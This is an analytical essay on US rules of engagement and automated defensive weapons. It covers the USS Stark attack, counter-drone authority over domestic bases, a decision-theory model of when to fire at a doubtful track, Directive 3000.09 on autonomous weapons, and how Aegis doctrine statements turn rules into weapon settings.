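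Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, who led the Navy's formal investigation, found the rules of engagement sufficient for the USS Stark to warn the aircraft and, if the warning failed, to defend itself. The ship's weapons could have done so "without requiring the ship to absorb the first hit", according to the passage quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. Sharp attributed the damage to serious failures of command. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Attack on the USS Stark* (1987) records that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs approved his findings that September, with changes that other senior officers had made as the findings moved up the chain of command.

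The captain, Glenn Brindel, and his weapons officer received reprimands and left the Navy. Admiral Kelso, who decided their punishment, spared them a court-martial, apparently in part because they had worked to save the ship after the attack. The Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers* also quotes him acknowledging that the attack was "unexpected" and came from a source "considered not likely" to be hostile. Kelso thus ended Brindel's career even though he accepted that the captain's estimate of the danger had been reasonable.

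Four days after the attack on the USS *Stark*, the Press' *U.S. Navy begins inquiry into Stark incident* (1987) reported that the word for US warships in the Gulf was now "defend yourselves". Admiral Bernsen, who commanded the ships there, said that they were on heightened alert but that the rules of engagement had not changed, and that they were not there to shoot down aircraft indiscriminately. The written rules were the same, but every captain now knew what had happened to a colleague who waited to fire. Less than fourteen months later, in the same waters, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* made the opposite error and shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard, though two cases can't prove that one led to the other.

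The *Stark* was slow to take steps that would have made it safer to wait before firing. A captain can warn an aircraft earlier, turn the ship so that its weapons have a clear field of fire, and take the gun off standby, all without shooting at anyone. Sharp's findings are therefore not advice to shoot sooner, and their lesson is narrower than "defend yourselves".

### Tower 22

On 28 January 2024 an attack drone launched by an Iranian-backed militia hit Tower 22, a small US outpost in north-eastern Jordan, and killed three American soldiers. US officials soon told reporters that troops at the base might have mistaken the drone for an American one due back at about the same time.

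That explanation does not seem to have held up. Within days, press accounts described an early military assessment that the base had failed to detect the drone, probably because it flew too low for the sensors. That assessment was not final, and the first explanation still circulates.

The remedy depends on whether the crew saw the drone. If they saw it and thought it was friendly, better identification would have helped. A greater readiness to shoot at doubtful tracks might also have helped, at the risk of shooting down American drones. If nobody saw it, no firing rule could have helped. Because the outpost was abroad, the standing rules already gave its commander all the authority needed to destroy an attacking drone.

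### Drones over bases at home

A base commander in Ohio who shoots down or jams a drone may violate federal laws that protect aircraft from sabotage and electronic communications from interception, a problem the commander in Jordan did not have. Congress first gave the Pentagon an exemption in the defence law for fiscal year 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service. The exemption, section 130i of title 10 of the U.S. Code (*Protection of certain facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft*), allows the department to track a drone, intercept its control signals, warn its operator, jam it, take control of it, or use "reasonable force" to destroy it.

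The exemption applies only to "covered" facilities and assets in the United States, which originally had to serve listed missions such as nuclear deterrence or missile defence. Meanwhile, drones kept appearing over other bases. President Trump's executive order of June 2025 described drone incursions over critical infrastructure, including military bases, as frequent and "often unidentified" (Federal Register, 2025).

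Hegseth's guidance of 8 December 2025 replaced about ten older memoranda. It counts unauthorised surveillance as a threat and allows defence beyond the fence line. The Department of War's fact sheet, *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*, explains that the department "intentionally did not provide overly prescriptive engagement criteria" because it wanted to trust commanders and give them maximum flexibility. Commanders are to judge the "totality of circumstances", and each had 60 days to write procedures for their base.

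Ten days later Congress amended the statute and widened the authority, as the amendment notes in the U.S. Code show. The secretary can now certify other bases, site by site, as critical to national defence if they are closed to regular public access. The protection also covers people who are physically present at a covered site, and trained contractors may operate the equipment. The whole authority now runs to the end of 2030. Part of it would otherwise have lapsed at the end of 2026.

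The same amendment added checks. The department's guidance must require "all due consideration" of the risk of injury or death, and a warning to the drone's operator when practicable, unless that would endanger people or compromise an investigation. Congress also narrowed a blanket exemption from federal criminal law to a list of specific offences. The department must publish a yearly report stating how often it acted against drones and whether it destroyed or seized each one "properly or improperly". If the Pentagon reports this honestly, the result will be one of the few public counts of mistaken defensive action.

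It is less clear how evenly the services apply the law. According to DroneLife, Section 912 of the December act ordered a report on how the services' interpretations of the authority differ, including what they count as a covered facility. In April 2026 the Department of War Office of Inspector General announced, in *Evaluation of the Military Services’ Implementation of Joint Interagency Task Force 401* (2026), an inquiry into how far the services had carried out the policy of the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. By July the defence bills for the next fiscal year contained many further counter-drone provisions, according to *Drones and National Security* (Wakefield, Inman and colleagues, 2026).

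Hegseth next told the officials who approve equipment to treat delay as an operational risk, in a memo dated 28 September 2026 that the Pentagon released on 2 October (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). The department's summary, reposted as *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026), gives the details. An official who refuses a request must write down the reason and send it to the task force. If an official has not acted after 30 days, the requester notifies the secretary's office. Legal reviews should generally take no more than ten days once the lawyers have the information they need. A service may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system and use unless something material has changed.

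A "corrected copy" followed, dated 5 November. It tells officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction", according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). The corrections are bureaucratic. They remove references to a particular deputy general counsel and send completed legal reviews through the task force's legal adviser.

Neither version changes when a commander may fire. According to the department's summary, the September memo does not change the rules for operational use, including those under section 130i, or authorise any compromise of public safety. But an official who turns down a jammer because it might interfere with an airport now leaves a record of having accepted a risk to the force. The reporting mentions no equivalent record for approving a system too soon, which the safety and legal reviews exist partly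 to prevent.

Civil aviation safety is the main concern weighed against force protection. Jamming can disrupt the radar, radio and satellite navigation of passing airliners. *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (Vincent, 2026) describes an agreement that five departments announced on 9 November 2026. Under it, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reviews proposed counter-drone systems and recommends ways to reduce the risk. If the FAA is not satisfied, it can take its own protective measures, "including restricting airspace" to keep airliners away from the system. The departments did not publish the agreement, and their description does not mention an FAA power to veto a system. Similarly, if the transportation secretary warns of harm to aviation safety, the statute requires the defence secretary to consult about reducing it.

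### How sure a commander needs to be

A commander facing a doubtful track can err by shooting at something harmless or by failing to shoot at an attacker. Simple decision theory shows how the priority on protecting the force affects the choice between these two risks.

Let p be the probability that the track is hostile, given everything the crew knows. Let C_false be the cost of a mistaken shot and C_miss the cost of a missed attack, and count a correct decision as costing nothing. Firing is a mistake only if the track is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. Holding fire is a mistake only if the track is hostile, so its expected cost is p × C_miss. Firing is the cheaper choice when

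p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If missing an attack and firing when there is none are equally bad, the commander should fire only when the probability of an attack is above 50%. If a missed attack is ten times worse, that threshold falls to about 9%, and if it is a hundred times worse, to about 1%. A duty to defend, a reprimand for waiting and a file marked "risk of inaction" all make a missed attack seem worse to the person deciding, so each lowers the threshold.

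Suppose that a missed attack is 100 times worse, that 1 track in 1,000 is hostile, and that an alarm goes off for 99% of attacks but also for 2% of harmless tracks. These inputs are illustrative and do not describe any real weapon. Over 100,000 tracks they give:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,097 | 97,903 | 100,000 |

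Of the 2,097 alarms, 99 are real, so an alarm means a 4.7% chance of attack. That is well above the 1% threshold, so the rule is to fire, and about 95% of those shots would be mistaken. The alarm is reasonably accurate by ordinary standards, but harmless tracks are so much more common than attacks that even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than real ones.

The rule still works as designed. If a mistaken shot counts as one unit of harm, firing at every alarm causes 1,998 units, while ignoring every alarm causes 9,900. Anyone who objects to this result has to dispute the inputs. With this alarm, firing is no longer the less harmful choice if a missed attack is less than about 20 times as bad as a mistaken shot, or if fewer than about 1 track in 5,000 is hostile. A second, independent sensor would also change the figures substantially.

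The same arithmetic applies to the *Stark*. Iraqi aircraft had flown 330 missions without attacking an American warship. Laplace's rule, a rough statistical method that adds one imaginary attack and one imaginary harmless flight to the record, puts the chance of an attack on the next mission at 1 in 332, or 0.3%. That is below the 1% threshold, so the crew had reason to be calm at the start. But any sign a little more than three times as common before an attack as on a routine flight would have raised the chance above 1%. A captain who fired whenever the chance passed 1% would probably have shot down one of the earlier, harmless Mirages long before May 1987.

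The model's biggest limitation is that it allows only two choices. A real crew can warn, manoeuvre, jam or wait a few seconds for another radar sweep, and waiting is less dangerous if there is another line of defence. If a short-range gun would stop 90% of the attackers that the captain lets through, the expected harm from waiting falls to a tenth, the threshold for firing rises to about 9%, and the same alarm no longer justifies a shot. Damage control has a similar effect, because a ship that can survive a hit can wait longer before firing. After the *Stark* attack, a panel under James Goodrich, a former Navy undersecretary, urged better firefighting equipment for future ships.

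The model also assumes that every shot works. If shots stop only half of attackers, the threshold doubles to about 2%. The harm from a mistake also varies. Destroying a hobbyist's drone over an empty field does very little harm, which makes a low threshold at a base fence easier to defend, but the same shot near a runway could bring down an airliner. The formula also leaves out the cumulative effect of mistakes. Any government would change the rule long before the count reached 1,998 mistaken shots.

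The standing rules require a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent and specify no probability, so the formula does not state the law. An officer who fired on a one-in-twenty chance of attack might have minimised the expected harm, but would struggle to tell an inquiry what the aircraft had done to demonstrate intent.

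## What policy lets a machine engage without asking

Someone has to decide beforehand which objects a gun in automatic mode may treat as attackers, because an inquiry cannot ask the gun what an aircraft did to demonstrate intent. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, sets out who must approve such a gun and under what conditions a crew may let it fire by itself. Its latest public text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a version from November 2012.

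The directive requires people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the applicable ROE, but it does not itself authorise anyone to fire. A captain can therefore let a weapon fire automatically only if the standing rules allow the force and the directive allows that use of the weapon.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's main standard is that the design of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must "allow" the people who command and operate them to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. Its glossary does not explain what level is appropriate. The word "allow" makes this a standard for designers, so a weapon can meet it if its crew is able to exercise judgment. The directive relies on training and doctrine to ensure that the crew does so.

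The standard does not require a person to approve each shot. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS before the 2023 reissue, pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the policy. It described a counter-drone official who thought the policy required a human in the loop.

The confusion persisted in June 2026, when NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quoted a Pentagon official saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". But under certain conditions, the directive allows the military to field weapons that need no operator once they are switched on. The official's statement is true only if switching the weapon on counts as being in the loop.

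For a last-ditch defensive gun, the standard roughly means that the crew exercises its judgement in advance, because nobody can usefully deliberate over a missile that is five seconds away. The crew decides whether to use automatic mode and which directions to cover, and checks whether any friendly aircraft are due. To support this advance judgement, the directive requires the weapon to complete its engagements within the time and area the commander intended or, if it can't, to stop or prompt the operator for more input. The controls must also make clear which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take by itself.

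### The senior review and the weapons that skip it

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. For development, they are the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The officials check, among other things, that the weapon's method of choosing targets accounts for the risk to non-targets, that its testing includes an enemy who fights back, and that lawyers have reviewed it. Before fielding, they also need evidence that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. A substantial change to the algorithms, the mission, the environment, the targets or the expected countermeasures requires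 a new review.

Most automated defences can avoid this process. The directive exempts operator-supervised autonomous weapons that engage "materiel targets" for "local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks", if they protect a staffed installation or a platform with people on board, such as a ship or vehicle. A time-critical attack presumably leaves too little time for a person to work through each decision, and a saturation attack involves too many objects at once. The glossary does not define "time-critical", "saturation" or "local". A salvo of missiles plainly qualifies, but a single slow drone that the crew has watched for ten minutes arguably does not.

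The limit to materiel targets protects fewer people than it might seem to. A sentry gun that selects individual people as targets does not qualify for the exemption. But the directive relies on the Pentagon's dictionary to define "materiel" and does not mention crewed aircraft. On the natural reading, a missile aimed at an aircraft engages an object, even though it will kill everyone inside. The limit would therefore not stop an automatic weapon from firing at an airliner, so the passengers' safety depends on a person or machine identifying the aircraft correctly.

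Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt from the review, but only if they have no mode meant for autonomous operation. An air defence system with an automatic setting counts as autonomous for this purpose even if its crew approves every shot. The exemption also depends on how the military intends to use the weapon. A regional commander needs specific approval to support an attack with a gun that was approved for defending a base.

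Another exemption covers autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel targets, and it does not require an operator to supervise them. A jammer that selects drones by itself could therefore skip the review and run unsupervised, even though it might disrupt the navigation of a passing airliner.

An exempt weapon still has to meet the directive's other requirements, including realistic testing, a legal review and the standard on human judgement. Officials are supposed to document why a weapon is exempt, once before development and again before fielding, but the directive doesn't require them to publish their reasons.

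The 2023 reissue changed several of these terms from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012):

| | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Crewed sites and platforms | Static defence of installations, onboard defence of platforms | The same, plus networked defence by weapons located elsewhere |
| Targets | No "selecting humans as targets" | Materiel targets only |
| Defence of uncrewed craft | No exemption | Exempt, with no requirement that the attack be time-critical or a saturation attack |
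| Lost communications | An explicit rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms | No explicit rule |
| Waiver of the senior review in urgent need | Could not cover the legal review | No such exception |

Commentators disagreed about how much this changed. Kahn (2023) concluded in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* that the reissued directive mostly clarified existing policy. Klare (2023) thought in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment* that the new text seemed designed to help bring such weapons into the arsenal. Kahn may be right about the directive as a whole, but Klare's reading fits defensive fire better, because the reissue let an exempt weapon protect a base or ship from a distance and added a class of protected craft.

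In urgent cases the deputy secretary of defence may waive the senior review, and since 2023 the waiver can include the legal review built into it. This change has a limited effect because a separate paragraph, which the waiver does not cover, still requires the military services to have lawyers review every such weapon. Under a later provision, summarised in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, the Pentagon must notify Congress of a waiver within 30 days and give the reasons and the duration.

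Outsiders know very little about how the review works in practice. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through it. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about particular weapons, a Pentagon spokesperson said the department could not comment. CSIS calls the review "incredibly rigorous", which is true of its written requirements. But the lack of known cases could mean that the requirements deter weak proposals, that the exemptions cover nearly everything the military wants, or that the cases are secret.

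### Errors, lost links and enemy interference

One of the directive's stated purposes is to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. It lists possible causes of failure, including human error, software faults, degraded communications, jamming, spoofing and decoys.

The directive defines minimising failure as reducing the risk of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean never engaging targets. This is the same trade-off as in the formula for a doubtful track, but the directive gives no figure for acceptable risk. It makes the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing research priorities that include setting minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

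An unintended engagement also differs slightly from a mistaken one. If a gun in automatic mode shoots down a friendly helicopter that the gun's crew never meant to attack, the definition clearly applies. If an operator mistakes a track for a fighter and approves the shot, the operator did intend to hit that object. A strict reader could therefore leave the second case out of a count of unintended engagements.

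If an uncrewed platform lost contact with its operator, the 2012 version barred any semi-autonomous weapon on board from selecting targets that an authorised person had not already chosen. The 2023 version omits this rule, though part of it survives by implication. A weapon designed to start choosing its own targets when the link fails has an autonomous mode, so it cannot use the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons.

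The directive requires weapons to be tested against opponents who adapt and take "realistic and practicable countermeasures". Weapons need protection against tampering and cyberattack, and those that use AI must be resilient to spoofing. After a weapon is fielded, the service that owns it must watch for changes in the design or the environment that call for new tests. These duties fall mainly on designers, testers and programme managers. The directive's only guidance for a watch officer who doubts the radar picture is to use the weapon with "appropriate care".

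### Whose self-defence it is

The SROE give the right of self-defence to commanders and service members, so a gun that fires by itself does so under authority that a commander granted beforehand. Granting that authority in advance makes the legal test harder to apply.

Suppose a captain receives a warning of a missile attack and puts the ship's gun in automatic mode at 2:00 a.m. At 2:10 the gun fires at a fast-approaching object. The captain decided at 2:00 that, in the circumstances of that night, anything matching the gun's settings would be an attack, but never judged whether this particular object was hostile. Under the SROE, whether an attack is imminent depends on the facts known to US forces "at the time", but the rules do not specify whether that means 2:00 or 2:10. If the ship learns at 2:05 that an allied helicopter is on its way, only the later time makes sense. The captain then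 has to change the settings or switch the gun off, because the earlier decision no longer fits the facts.

One objection is that the SROE require an assessment of *all* the facts and circumstances, whereas the gun checks only a few measurements. The best reply is that the captain can weigh political tension, intelligence warnings and the local pattern of traffic before switching the gun on, because these usually change over hours or days. An incoming object's speed and course change within seconds, and the gun measures those better than a person can. This argument is good as long as nothing else changes quickly, but it is much weaker when the object's identity changes, as with the helicopter.

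The authority also ends when the threat does, so the weapon's settings need to include conditions for stopping as well as starting. If an object turns away and the gun keeps firing, the captain no longer has the authority to fire, even though the gun is still following its settings.

The official who spoke to NOTUS said responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with "the human operator and the chain of command". This fits the SROE and the directive, but it leaves open how to divide responsibility among the captain who switched the gun on, the operator who watched it and the superior who approved its settings.

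### Uncrewed ships and drones

In August 2022 an Iranian naval vessel towed an unarmed American drone boat in the Persian Gulf, then released it after a US patrol ship and a helicopter arrived. If the drone boat had carried a gun, it is doubtful whether it should have fired to prevent its capture.

The SROE offer a fair amount of support for firing, since a hostile act need not endanger anyone's life. A drone boat is part of some unit's equipment, so that unit's commander can defend it, even from hundreds of miles away. The directive allows for some of this defense to be automatic, since it exempts operator-supervised weapons that engage materiel targets to defend "operationally deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and/or vessels".

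The arguments against extending self-defence to uncrewed boats start from the purpose of the right, which is to protect people. An uncrewed boat has nobody aboard to face the threat of death or serious injury that Corn's standard requires. The custom on which Trumbull bases unit self-defence presumably developed around troops and crews. The standing rules are also more cautious about defending satellites, most of which have no crew.

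The formula for a doubtful track supports the same conclusion. If losing the boat would be as bad as firing on an innocent fishing crew, the threshold for firing would be a 50% probability that the track is hostile. For most drone boats even 50% seems too low, since the choice is between a machine and people's lives. But some uncrewed craft matter more than their price suggests, because they may provide forward radar for a crewed ship or carry missiles that an enemy could capture.

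It makes more sense to treat an uncrewed boat as equipment belonging to a unit whose commander is elsewhere than as a unit itself. No superior may limit unit self-defence, so if the boat were a unit, an admiral could not order it to hold fire, which would be absurd. If it is equipment, the commander may defend it but may also decide to lose it. On this view, the people who set up the boat's weapon are free to choose how cautious to make it, and should usually make it more cautious than the gun on a crewed ship.

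By contrast, the 2023 exemption for defending uncrewed craft does not require the attack to be time-critical or a saturation attack, and it does not limit the weapon to local defence. The directive gives no reason, but the drafters may have thought that a distant operator would often respond too slowly even to a slow attack, because the link adds delay and can fail.

If that was the reason, it is hard to reconcile with the requirement of supervision, because an enemy can remove the supervisor by jamming the link. The directive's definition concerns the weapon's design, so the weapon arguably keeps its exemption when the link is down. A safer design would stop firing when it lost contact, but an enemy could then disarm the craft by jamming it before boarding. The 2012 rule on lost communications did not settle this because it applied only to semi-autonomous weapons, and neither version of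 the directive specifies whether the military should accept the risk of unsupervised fire or the risk of a disarmed craft.

### The revision that President Trump ordered

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued by President Trump on 5 June 2026, gave the secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The update must keep up with AI, "respect the chain of command and operational authorities" and follow the memorandum's general policy. That policy calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for rigorously tested systems that are reliable, robust and controllable.

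It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline or what any update changed. The department has since continued to reorganise around uncrewed weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets 1 October 2027 as the date for a new four-star command to begin initial operations. The article doesn't mention a new directive, but this is weak evidence that none exists, since the article is about the command.

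The main argument for moving faster is the speed of the threat. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that a new policy can be out of date within six months and that the United States has to be able to respond to what its adversaries bring into battle. Hegseth makes a similar argument about defence in his counter-drone memo of September 2026, writing that protection against drones "will not be delayed by self-imposed restrictions". Vincent reports that the memo orders a single process to cut the time for approving tested systems to operate from months to days or weeks.

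The senior review cannot be the main cause of delay for defensive weapons, though, because the exemption lets most of them avoid it. Loosening the review would mostly help weapons that attack or that work without a supervisor. A revision could still change automated defence a great deal if it reduced testing or widened the exemption, for instance by dropping the supervision requirement.

A revision could also make the policy stricter. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, published after Trump's order, argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. In a networked air defence, that software may serve many launchers. If the Pentagon treated it as a weapon, one software update could require a new check of the whole network.

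### Gallego's warning and the Senate bill

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, wrote to Hegseth a week after Trump's order. He warned that an update that significantly cut safeguards would risk "friendly fire and civilian harm incidents" affecting American troops, allies and the people of host countries (Gallego, 2026).

Gallego also argues that a host government might restrict American bases or overflights after such an incident, which would give an adversary that wanted this outcome a reason to manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into firing at the wrong thing. The argument is plausible, and it applies especially to automated defences, which often stand on allied territory and respond to signals that an outsider can send. Gallego cites no case in which anyone has done this, and one of his six questions is whether the Pentagon has assessed the possibility.

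He asked for answers by 26 June. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* adds that the department had been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who oversaw the 2023 rewrite, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to put reliability first in the weapons it fields, though he thought Congress could usefully write the human role into law.

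The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027, finishing work on it on 10 June. The bill would write the existing review into law and require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). This goes further than the directive, which requires a design that *allows* such judgement, but neither text defines "appropriate".

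It does require that people be able to supervise the weapon, stop it and take manual control, and that the system keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. For an automatic gun, the records may be the most useful of these requirements, since an investigator could use them to see why it fired.

The bill would also set up a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are especially useful for defensive weapons because shootdowns are rare, and a false alarm that an operator cancels in time can reveal the same fault without anyone being hurt.

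In its text, the committee urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons. It also relies on the Pentagon's operational test office to check that the weapons work, although the department's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds. As of mid-June, the bill had not yet reached the Senate floor.

### Defensive weapons in the UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. The talks work by consensus, and a group of government experts was due to report to the treaty's review conference in 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* noted in March 2026 that international forums still had no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system.

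If an autonomous weapon is defined as any system that selects and engages targets without human intervention, the definition covers the Phalanx, a defensive gun that navies have used for decades. States that want to keep such guns can ask for a narrower definition, or accept the broad one and argue over the rules attached to it.

The main proposals for regulating autonomous weapons would still allow automated defensive weapons. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and limiting the others by type of target, place, duration and human supervision. A gun that fires only at missiles approaching a warship could meet those limits fairly easily. It could even more easily meet the standard in a draft that the United States and several allies submitted in 2023, which would ban only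 weapons that cannot comply with the existing law of war.

The American exemption and the Red Cross proposal both rely on a human supervisor, and neither favours weapons that select people as targets. They differ most over crewed aircraft. A supervised weapon that fires automatically at a crewed aircraft can qualify for the American exemption if it is defending a ship, but the Red Cross's proposed ban on targeting people might cover the pilot, depending on how the treaty is worded.

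## How the rules become settings in a defensive weapon

The software in an automatic weapon compares sensor readings with values that people have set. It cannot apply a phrase such as "demonstrated hostile intent", so before a gun can fire by itself under the standing rules, someone has to turn a test that depends on all the known facts into a few limits on things a radar can measure.

### From the order to the shot

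A commander first issues an order that includes the ROE for the theatre, any supplemental measures, and a status that sets how freely air defence units may fire. To match that order, a ship's captain or a battery commander then sets the weapon's mode, the directions it covers, and what an object must be doing before the weapon may shoot at it. When a track appears, the software or an operator classifies it, usually as friendly, neutral, unknown or hostile. Either the software or the operator then decides whether to fire.

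Once the crew has chosen the settings, software can do the rest. On ships with the Ship Self-Defense System, according to the Navy training text *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, a computer combines radar detections, intercepted radio emissions and IFF replies into a single track and ranks the threats. It then displays a recommendation to fire or, in automatic mode, fires. In that mode it can also jam the attacker, launch a decoy or release chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that looks like a ship on radar. Chaff over open water hurts nobody, so a crew might reasonably want to automate its release and keep the missiles under manual control.

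Crews enter many of the settings themselves. The US Department of Defense specification *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)* requires the manuals for a ship's combat system to explain how a crew inserts "doctrine" (rules stored in the computer) to adjust and select the system's automated reactions. The manuals must also describe what the system can and cannot do in manual, semi-automatic and automatic operation, partly to help officers develop their ship's doctrine.

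### What the software can measure

Speed is the easiest thing to measure, but it is a poor way to tell threats from other traffic. Many anti-ship missiles fly just below the speed of sound, at 550 to 600 knots, which is not much faster than a cruising airliner. A propeller-driven attack drone may be no faster than a light aircraft. Height is more useful, since few harmless aircraft fly thirty feet above the waves. But some missiles dive from high altitude, and every airliner flies low during takeoff and landing.

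Heading matters because an attacker has to come close. If **r** is the object's position relative to the ship and **v** its velocity relative to the ship, and both keep a straight course, the object will be closest after a time

t = −(**r** · **v**) / |**v**|²

and will then be at a distance |**r** + t**v**|. A rule might count an object as a threat only if that distance is under one nautical mile. When the object is still fifteen miles away, this means that it is pointing within about four degrees of the ship. A gentle turn, or a small error in the measured course, can move it in or out of the category.

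An IFF reply is the only one of these inputs that bears directly on identity. A friendly military transponder answers a coded query with a coded reply, which is good evidence of a friend. Airliners answer with a civil code, which is weaker evidence because an enemy can copy it. Silence proves very little, but crews have sometimes had to act on it. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that the IFF equipment itself might be faulty and advised getting as many aircraft as possible to look at a silent contact. If time was short, though, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy", as quoted in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A person can weigh that advice against other evidence, but software set to treat silence as hostile will do so every time.

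The remaining inputs are corridors and zones that airspace staff mark on a map. Friendly or civil aircraft should be safe inside the corridors, while unidentified aircraft get closer attention inside the zones. The Joint Chiefs of Staff define several of these areas in their airspace doctrine, including base defence zones, restricted areas and standard routes for Army aircraft. The areas help only if the pilot knows about them and can comply with them, and if the weapon's computer has the current version.

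### Weapons control status

Commanders use weapons control status to tell air defence units how much they need to know about an aircraft before firing. It has three levels, all subject to the ROE:

| Status | What a unit may fire at | An unidentified aircraft that does not answer |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Anything it has not identified as friendly | The unit may fire |
| Tight | Only what it has identified as hostile | The unit needs evidence that the aircraft is hostile |
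| Hold | Nothing, except in self-defence or on a formal order | The unit may fire only if the aircraft is attacking or about to attack |

A change from "tight" to "free" therefore permits fire at any unidentified aircraft in the area, where previously an aircraft had to be identified as hostile first. Commanders tend to use "free" where they expect few friendly aircraft and "hold" where there are many.

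The authority belongs to the area air defence commander or a qualified regional or sector commander. US Air Force doctrine lists the status as one of three tools that these officers can delegate to the tactical level. The others are air defence warnings, which indicate how likely an attack is, and fire control orders, which direct particular engagements, for example by telling a unit to cease fire. The area commander also sets the conditions under which lower control centres may use the delegated authority, depending on the threat and the complexity of the fighting.

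The weapons control status makes little difference to a last-ditch gun, since even "hold" allows self-defence, but for a long-range missile battery it can determine whether an unknown aircraft is shot down. "Tight" allows fire only at aircraft identified as hostile. This offers less protection if the battery identifies aircraft automatically, because the same software may then both label an aircraft hostile and recommend firing at it.

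A status order goes to people, so it changes what an automatic weapon does only when a person or a data link changes the weapon's settings to match.

### Doctrine statements on Aegis

Aegis is the combat system on the US Navy's cruisers and destroyers. The Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes it as covering "from detection to kill", with a radar that can track more than 100 targets at once. The crew controls its automation through doctrine statements, which are if-then rules that specify an action for any track that meets certain conditions.

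Some statements only sort tracks. CSET describes one type that automatically sends an IFF query to anything in a chosen area, and another that labels tracks by their position, speed, course and IFF response. A third type, Drop-Track, deletes tracks that look false, such as echoes from bad weather. A careless Drop-Track statement could hide a real attacker from the crew, which is the opposite of the danger most bad settings create.

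Other statements concern firing, and Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) gives the best public account of them. Scharre, a defence analyst and former soldier, watched an Aegis crew fire at simulated targets under Captain Galluch, who had commanded the destroyer USS *Ramage*. In manual operation, the sailors worked through each step and launched a missile in well under a minute. In Semi-Auto, the computer did part of the work and cut that time by more than half. In Auto SM, the system picks out threatening targets and a person gives the order to fire. In Auto-Special, it fires without human action, and in the demonstration the missile launched within a few seconds.

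Even then, the crew could still physically prevent the weapons from firing. No power reaches the weapons until a key at the tactical action officer's station is turned to green, and the officer turned it back to red as soon as the missile had launched. In a final run, the crew let the computer fire a simulated missile and then destroyed it in flight.

Only the captain may activate weapons doctrine, but the captain can delegate this authority in writing to the tactical action officer. Galluch saw no reason to keep doctrine active unless he expected a fight, and he was comfortable spending months in the Gulf without it on, provided that it was "set up and tested and ready to go". He wanted it available because the watch has only ten or twelve people, who may be controlling fighters and fighting off patrol boats when several cruise missiles arrive from different directions.

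Scharre concludes that Aegis doctrine captures the captain's intent. The doctrine can be specific enough that a destroyer carries different statements in the western Pacific and the Persian Gulf, because it faces different missiles in each. However, the demonstration took place in a simulator, in front of a visitor, with an experienced captain in charge. It is good evidence of how the Navy means its crews to use Aegis, but weaker evidence of what a tired crew does in the third month of a deployment.

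### Patriot, Phalanx and Iron Dome

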